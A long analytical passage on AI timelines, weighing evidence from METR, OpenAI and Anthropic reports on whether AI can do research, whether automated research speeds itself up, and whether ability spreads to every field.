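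Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. METR found this ability on work where progress is easy to verify, but the same agents were significantly weaker on problems that called for strategic judgement. The debate over the first condition is largely about which kind of work AI research is.

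### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks most of AI research is close enough to the first kind. He changed his mind about timelines in the autumn of 2026, and mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel says that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from high-school competitions, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open research problems, although at first these were often obscure and their solutions were nearly in the literature already. Then OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize.

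Mowshowitz's *AI #196* has since reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved another of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could check 17 million lines by reading them, so the case illustrates how much this progress relies on automatic verification.

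Patel expects AI research to go the same way, and perhaps more easily. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a long list of proved conjectures as a means to better theories. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it can test a recipe by trying it. Patel adds that the last 15 years of progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI, didn't require much new theory. He thinks an AI that could only work through well-specified questions would be enormously valuable to AI companies, even though it would be of limited use to mathematics.

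He also thinks that many useful discoveries in AI could be made by connecting existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, called attention, as a way to spread training across many chips and carry information across long texts. Current AI is unusually good at this kind of discovery because its training data covers every neighbouring field and it can keep trying combinations.

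### Ord on questions and new fields

The philosopher Toby Ord had already warned against reading too much into the mathematical results. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written in August 2026, he describes mathematics as several layers of work. Calculators automated numerical calculation, which had taken up roughly half the working lives of eminent mathematicians. Software then took over most symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations, and AI is now automating proof. Ord places asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof, and considers them more important.

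Choosing good research questions is hard because there are so many possible ones. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. Ord imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. If it went through the statements one by one, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, a well-known question about points in the plane that AI resolved in May 2026. Being able to judge whether a given question is interesting wouldn't be enough either, because the machine wouldn't have time to look at them all. It would have to go almost straight to the good ones, as mathematicians somehow do.

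Ord tries to quantify how much of a result is already contained in the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the finished theorem except one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question already contains 199. This illustrates that a good question is an achievement, but the number of missing bits doesn't measure the effort needed to find them. The Riemann hypothesis was posed in 1859, and its one missing bit has occupied many of the best mathematicians for over a century and a half.

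Creating new fields is even further from anything AI has done. For example, Descartes joined geometry to arithmetic, and 19th-century mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces and higher dimensions. Ord says someone could have explained the central ideas of those later expansions to Euclid in an afternoon, yet it took another two thousand years for anyone to think of them.

He thinks there was very little evidence about whether AI could do these things, and he allows that it may acquire both abilities very quickly. But he gives a reason to expect a delay. Nobody has a good test of whether a question is worth asking, so developers have no reliable reward for training the skill. He compares choosing questions to choosing hypotheses in science, where people usually credit the experiment and forget how few of the possible hypotheses were worth testing.

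Patel quotes Ord's conclusion and accepts the facts in it, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. If AI can get that far on well-specified problems alone, the missing abilities may not hold back a field like AI research, where the overall goal is given and a score measures progress.

The reply is sound about the goal, but it leaves out the choice of experiments, which is more like Ord's problem than like proof. "Make training cheaper" is a clear goal, but millions of possible changes might serve it. A computer can check a step in a proof with very little computation, but to check a training recipe it has to train a model, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Trying one possibility after another is therefore practical in mathematics in a way that it often isn't in AI research. An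 AI without good judgement about which experiments to run would waste a lot of computing power. How much better judgement can save is part of the second condition.

Some of a company's goals have no existing score, so someone has to invent one, which is itself a research task.

### Tests of research judgement

In its November measurements, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the METR researchers who assessed the designs considered none of them useful. In another test, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

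A few researchers at one organisation decided what counted as useful, and they may have wanted something quite specific. The result is still striking given a time horizon of a working week, because these models can build complicated software, and an evaluation is mostly software once somebody has the idea. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

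### What OpenAI's records show

Tests like these use tasks chosen for the purpose. AI companies also have records of what happens when their researchers give agents real work, and OpenAI has published more of these records than any other company. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

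The phrase "under human direction" includes cases where people stepped in during a task. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. It found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. A time horizon assumes that the model works alone, so not all of these successes would count towards one.

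A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), found that between March and October its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks that take an afternoon, when benchmark results suggested they could handle tasks that take a week.

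The averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. Some of the lowest rates are for programming, so a lack of judgement about what to try can't fully explain the failures.

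OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas in its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that they credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said AI had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

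That is a small shift over two months, and it depends on people's memories of who thought of what. The shift does fit Patel's expectation that AI will contribute by connecting existing ideas. Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than agents at choosing directions, and some complain that they have to check the agents' sloppy output closely before using more computing power on it. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

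### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

Ramez Naam thinks forecasts should be based on records of this kind instead of benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the same day as METR's new measurements, he combines OpenAI's two reports with a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

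For comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This predicts horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam estimates that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those for real work.

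Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on people with general programming skill, and an expert who knows the particular system might finish up to ten times faster. Naam mentions this but replies that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. If the full factor of ten applied, though, only a factor of three or four would be left to explain. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress, and a 3.3-fold gap equals about seven. Being off by either amount would be a serious error in a forecast for 2027 but would not rule out 2030.

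How fast the horizon grows matters more than the size of the gap, because fast enough growth would soon close it. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, and draws the same kind of curve that METR uses through their success rates.

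| OpenAI's agents working without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's pessimism therefore depends heavily on using the stricter 80% measure, and people who use the 50% horizon could see fast progress in the same records.

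If the 50% horizon on real work kept doubling every five months, it would reach a work-week in summer 2028 and a work-month in spring 2029. That would be too late for a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, but soon enough for a forecast of 2030. The 80% horizon would not reach a work-month until well after 2030.

The 80% row lies far outside the range of the data, though, and is sensitive to small changes in it. If October's 35% had been 34%, the result would be 20 minutes instead of 16. OpenAI also warns that researchers changed what they asked agents to do as the models improved. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to avoid hopeless requests, and understate it if they began to hand over harder tasks of the same length. METR can give every model the same tasks, which is the main advantage of a benchmark over company records.

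On benchmarks, METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown together. If the 50% horizon is now growing faster than the 80% horizon on real work, agents are getting better at occasionally completing long tasks but not at reliably completing shorter ones. A few more months of OpenAI's data, with success rates for tasks under an hour, would show whether this is happening.

### What would show that AI can do research

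A trial of whole research projects would be better evidence than longer benchmark horizons or more proofs, which wouldn't settle the matter because both come from work that a computer can check. Agents would receive a few dozen broad goals, with the computing power and the months that a human team would have. Experts who didn't know whether people or agents had done the work would compare the results. The condition would be met if they valued the agents' projects as highly as those of good human researchers and nobody had stepped in to rescue the agents.

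Company records could provide similar evidence. Agents would have to succeed without help on most tasks lasting several weeks, including building training environments and designing evaluations, where they were weak in 2026. Researchers would also have to credit AI with many of the central ideas in a new model.

The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on whether a company would rather keep its AI or its people. OpenAI asked researchers a similar question in the survey for its November report, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. For AI to meet the definition, that figure would have to be close to 100%, and the trade would have to be permanent.

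OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A superhuman one could appear in 2027 only if OpenAI beat that target or another company built one sooner.

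## Second condition: AI research that speeds itself up

AI that can do research could help build AI that does research better. Most of the short-timeline forecasts rely on this loop to get from an automated researcher in 2027 or 2028 to superintelligence soon afterwards. But AI can speed up research without starting such a loop. If a new coding tool doubles the productivity of every researcher at an AI company, the company will move faster. It will speed up again only if the models built with that tool help researchers even more than the tool did.

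People use "recursive self-improvement" for both cases. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead when the acceleration of AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. This can happen before AI does all of the research. It might also never happen, despite Good's prediction, if each improvement makes the next much harder to find.

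### A model of the loop

Economists already had a model for this, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by less than that, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

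Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort R grows in proportion to software efficiency A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ because of the extra effort and by 2^(−β) because the remaining improvements are harder. The combined factor is 2^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1.

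With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate rises by 15% at each doubling, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Gain in efficiency | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 12 years |
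| 33,000-fold (15 doublings) | 3.4 years | 7.5 years | 33 years |

At β = 0.8, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 3.9 years. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so λ or β would have to change at some point. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the strength of the loop to vary over time. The three cases differ little at first, so it would be hard to tell from a year or two of measurements whether the loop is sustaining itself or dying out.

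A self-sustaining loop can still be too slow for the shortest forecasts. Aschenbrenner imagined a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency within a year, but at β = 0.8 that gain would take three and a half years. His scenario also requires a large jump in the speed of progress at the start, when a company first puts very large numbers of automated researchers to work. If progress became ten times as fast, the first doubling would take 18 days and the whole gain about four months.

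A big enough jump could make up for a weak loop. At β = 1.25, the same tenfold jump would produce about nine doublings in the first year, which is four and a half years of progress at the old pace. Progress would keep slowing after that. A short forecast could therefore come true without a self-sustaining loop if superintelligence were only a few years of ordinary progress away.

### How a one-time speed-up fades

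For now, people direct the research, and AI companies keep adding both researchers and chips. If λ and β are both 1 and research effort triples each year, efficiency also triples each year. Now suppose a new tool gives research effort a one-time doubling on top of that growth. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, but it falls to 1.4 times the old pace after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because the researchers reach the harder problems sooner. Progress eventually returns to its original speed, leaving the company seven or eight months ahead of where it would have been.

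To stay at twice the old pace, the company would need research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. This is why many people at METR doubted there would be a large acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, reports that they thought a clear acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in some other input, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power.

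AI itself could be that input. If Anthropic did spend a year moving about twice as fast as before, AI's help probably grew during the year. But this wouldn't make the acceleration self-sustaining, because the company was also hiring people and using more computing power.

### When experiments need scarce computing power

Automated researchers can write code for a thousand experiments, but they need chips to run them. A simple way to model this limit is to replace R with labour^α × experimental compute^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. If the number of chips is fixed and only labour grows in step with A, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(αλ−β).

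The earlier example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, no longer accelerates if labour and computing power count equally (α = 0.5). Each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and acceleration would need an α above 0.8. In this kind of formula, α should roughly equal labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With α at one third, λ/β would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

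That may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If that requirement fell in step with A, the same chips could run twice as many experiments after each doubling of A, and the loop would be as strong as before. The saving is smaller if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models. On the other hand, the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, a company could add automated researchers without making any more progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the economics paper, tried to measure how well labour and chips substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive.

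Progress could also come in spurts if AI is much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose training has two processes that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls by just under half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Some parts can also only be improved a little. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

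Anthropic has a test of this kind, in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speed is easy to check, so AI should improve quickly at this task. How much these speedups help Anthropic depends on how much of its computing goes into code that can still be sped up this much.

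The loop also takes time to complete. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and its return as better research. For example, if each generation of models makes research 30% faster, research becomes 2.9 times as fast after two years of six-month generations, but 23 times as fast after two years of two-month generations. Companies may therefore gain a lot from using a model internally as soon as it is ready. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

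### How strong the loop was in September

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, so they collected estimates of both. Staff numbers at leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips 3.3-fold, so threefold a year is a reasonable figure for effort.

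Estimates of efficiency vary much more. One estimate is a 2.5-fold yearly gain for the first stage of training the largest models, which implies a λ/β of 0.8. Two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold, which imply 1.1 and 2.1. The available data are therefore not enough to tell even whether λ/β is above or below 1.

A λ/β above 1 is enough only if research effort rises in step with efficiency. The full condition also includes how much better software raises AI's capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research. The paper combined these links using the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, it estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% since coding agents came out.

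Research productivity doubles every five points at 15% a point, and every eight points at 9%. The loop therefore had about 60% of the strength it needed, which the paper describes as "not currently strong enough". The authors call the calculation rough and say that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But if engineers exaggerate how much AI helps them, the true figure was below 9%.

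Ramez Naam was much more pessimistic in the same month, estimating that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 9% and 15% differ by less than a factor of two. Someone who accepts Cunningham and colleagues' figure could reasonably expect the loop to sustain itself after another generation or two of models. If Naam is right, that is unlikely in 2027 unless the loop strengthens very quickly.

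### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence came two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work, which included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

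METR's headline figure, 1.9 times the earlier pace, depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that a previous estimate that excluded the newest of these models was about 1.7 times.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

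METR's estimate also drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case including those companies could distort the result. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, so the acceleration may not extend far beyond Anthropic.

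METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. If it were 1.3, most of the apparent doubling would be measurement error, and if it were 3, AI progress would already be faster than many of the aggressive forecasts assumed.

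The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

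AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon. In the model's terms, AI is increasing research effort, but that effort can't yet grow in step with the software.

### What Anthropic redacted

Mowshowitz says that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among the missing material. Cunningham and colleagues had asked companies for similar information, including how quickly their in-house algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These numbers would narrow down λ/β and show how much AI adds to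 research effort.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His argument has some merit, since a list of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do so. But withholding the details also means that the company with the most to gain from the research decides what outsiders may know about its pace.

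The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The work also had smaller limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

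On the same day, METR published a second document, about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

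METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its first such review, in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the supporting evidence inadequate. One complaint was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

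### From lines of code to faster progress

Anthropic's own figures sound much more dramatic than METR's. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. It also succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

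The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

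A large gain at one stage can shrink to a small one at the next. Suppose a researcher's output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so that eight times the code means twice the output. If labour and computing power count equally in research, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, doubling every researcher's output makes the company's progress about 1.4 times as fast. These exponents are assumed rather than measured, but the order of the steps is the same whatever their values.

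The staff surveys raise a similar problem. The 12-fold productivity gain that employees reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If they were right and AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the formula puts αλ at only about 0.2. Extra labour would then add so little that automating the remaining work would be unlikely to start a self-sustaining loop. METR's earlier research on such surveys suggests that employees may greatly overestimate their own speed-up. If they do, extra labour adds more than this estimate implies, and a self-sustaining loop is more likely.

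Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticised these surveys for capturing mostly "vibes". It considered one reading of Anthropic's position in which overall progress might double only when the survey figure reached 40x. METR estimates that overall progress doubled when the figure was about 12x. Either AI's help sped up progress more than that reading implied, or factors other than AI contributed more to the doubling than METR thinks.

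### What a speed-up buys

Nobody knows how much progress separates today's AI from superintelligence. If reaching superintelligence would take eight years at the pace before October 2025, it would take four years at a constant two times that pace. If the speed-up started at two and doubled steadily every year, it would take about 1.9 years. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points within METR's range.

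| Speed-up at the start | Stays constant | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 6.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.4x | 5.7 years | 3.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 2x | 4.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 3x | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |

A constant speed-up of 3x rather than 1.3x brings the forecast date forward by three and a half years, but if the speed-up doubles every year, starting at 3x rather than 1.3x brings it forward by less than one year. Whether the speed-up is growing therefore matters more to a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 than its exact size today.

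METR's headline figure compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it can't show whether the speed-up is still growing. METR lists recent increases in some growth rates as one reason its estimate may be too low. Another year of data from Anthropic, or similar access to a second company, would be much more informative.

A speed-up that doubles every year also requires research effort to grow extremely fast. If λ and β are both 1 and the starting point is the old threefold growth, effort would have to grow at a rate of 18-fold a year when progress is twice as fast as before, and more than 160-fold a year when it is four times as fast. No company could hire people or buy chips that quickly, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from AI researchers that multiply and improve as the software does.

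## Third condition: ability in every field, not only AI research

Suppose research does speed itself up, and by the end of 2027 a company has an AI that does AI research better than anyone alive. That AI could still give mediocre legal advice and be unable to judge whether a business plan will work. By most definitions, it wouldn't be a superintelligence until it beat the best people in law, business and every other intellectual field.

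Current AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. In many other fields, results take years to appear or experts disagree about what counts as good work, so developers have no quick score to train on. Experts also know a lot that they have never written down. Situational Awareness describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who kept replying that the results were already predictable. The senior researcher had learned this from years of trying things out. An AI could gain the same experience by running experiments in a data centre, but it couldn't gain a diplomat's experience there.

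### How long forecasters expect the gap to last

*AI 2027* divides progress from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence into two stages. The SAR first becomes a "superintelligent AI researcher" (SIAR), whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The SIAR then has to become similarly outstanding at every other intellectual task. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI's help or extra chips, and how much AI would speed up the work.

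| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up, start to end | Time with AI | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 4 months | 2 weeks to 56 years |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 2 months | 4 days to over 100 years |

The speed-ups depend partly on a survey of eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best instead of average. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. An SIAR is above an SAR by twice the gap between average and best, which multiplies the speed-up by about ten. Three professional forecasters who looked at the first stage separately estimated that it would take a year instead of four months.

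The group's later estimates are longer. According to the AI Futures Project, in December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at ten. These figures include the time from the automated coder to the SAR, so the gap after the SAR should be shorter.

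At the time of the interview, Lifland's median for the time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was only about 1.25 years, though his median dates for the two were 2032 and 2035. Subtracting the dates overstates the gap. The time until the automated coder and the time from then to TED-AI could both be very long, so adding the second delay makes the median date later by more than that delay's own median.

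The November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a short wait between an SAR and TED-AI. Suppose one forecaster in the group gives a 70% chance to an SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance, the middle of the group's range, to TED-AI before 2028. TED-AI would then arrive before 2028 in about five out of seven cases where an SAR arrives in 2027.

Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do every job before it far surpasses humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Tom Davidson's own report for Open Philanthropy focuses on the period before AI reaches human level, where he thinks the more important disagreement lies.

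The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI research needs so many abilities that AI might automate ordinary work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research needs many abilities, but they expect companies, which have the incentive and the data, to automate it early. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the SAR will arrive later but will already be good at most other things. A forecaster who thinks the first condition is very demanding should therefore give the third a higher conditional probability.

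### Why better AI research might be enough

Training methods apply to many fields. A method that lets AI learn from fewer examples could help it with tax law as well as programming, and faster research would produce more such methods.

In the AI Futures Project's December update, Kokotajlo names two weaknesses of current AI that he considers especially plausible obstacles. It needs far more data than people do, and it doesn't keep learning on the job as they do. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on either. But he doubts that AI must overcome these weaknesses before it can automate most AI research, and he expects automated researchers to make the needed breakthroughs soon afterwards. On his view, the obstacles to ability in other fields are problems in AI research, so an SAR could work on them.

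*AI 2027* counts the spread of ability from AI research to every other field as half the size of the step from SAR to SIAR, because many of the skills should transfer. In its formula, each full step multiplies the total research done so far by 2.25. With single values in place of ranges, that total is about 34 years' worth when the SIAR arrives, and the remaining one and a half steps need another 80. If breadth took one and a half steps instead of half a step, the remaining two and a half steps would need about 220 years' worth. At the speed-ups in the table, this would lengthen the last stage from about seven weeks to four and a half months.

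Even a large mistake about how well skills transfer therefore changes the forecast little. The forecast depends much more on the assumption that nearly all the work can go hundreds of times faster. If one year of that work had to go at normal speed, it would take longer than all the rest combined.

The model that replaced this one also covers breadth in little detail. Its creators call its conversion of AI research ability into general ability "very rough", and it assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland lengthened his timeline partly because data might be harder to get than this assumption implies. Another forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), does not predict the time from SAR to superintelligence.

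### Learning without a quick score

Aschenbrenner's example of AI passing the human level is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned from the best human games, then played against itself and quickly became superhuman. Every game of Go ends with a winner, so AlphaGo could learn from each one. A criminal sentence or a school curriculum has no such result, and its effects may take decades to appear.

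Developers can sometimes avoid waiting for slow results by using past data. *AI 2027* suggests training an AI on everything up to six months ago and asking it to predict the most promising research breakthroughs since then. The same could work with old court cases, company accounts and patient records, whose outcomes are already known. But a record shows only what happened after the decision somebody actually made, so if the AI would have chosen a different treatment, nobody knows how the patient would have done.

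The problem already exists within AI research. *AI 2027* gives a 30% chance that getting from superhuman coding to superhuman research requires solving a scientific problem, for instance because research is harder to score than code. It guesses that people would need about five years to solve it without help from AI. An SAR would have dealt with at least part of this problem, so building one would be good evidence that AI can learn judgement, though weaker evidence for fields where feedback is much slower than in AI research.

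By late 2026, AI's abilities were uneven. It had begun to solve open research problems in mathematics and could finish some programming tasks that take a person a working week, but it was still poor at designing AI evaluations and building training environments. These weaknesses could slow its progress in other fields, because teaching an AI law or medicine requires new training environments, and checking what it has learned requires new evaluations.

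The evidence for these weaknesses comes from a few kinds of task at METR and OpenAI, and it doesn't show how fast AI is improving at such work. A forecaster would learn more if experts graded successive models on the same open-ended tasks without knowing which model did each one.

The AI Futures Project has a similar gap in its data. It uses the speed at which AI has passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how quickly AI will gain research judgement. Those measures mostly exist for skills that people can score, so the estimate is probably too fast for other skills.

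### Experiments that run at their own speed

AI could design better experiments and run more of them at once, but it couldn't speed up the processes that some of them measure. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years. Researchers studying ageing in mice have to wait for the mice to age, and a company has to go through a few budgets and a crisis before anyone can judge a new way of organising it.

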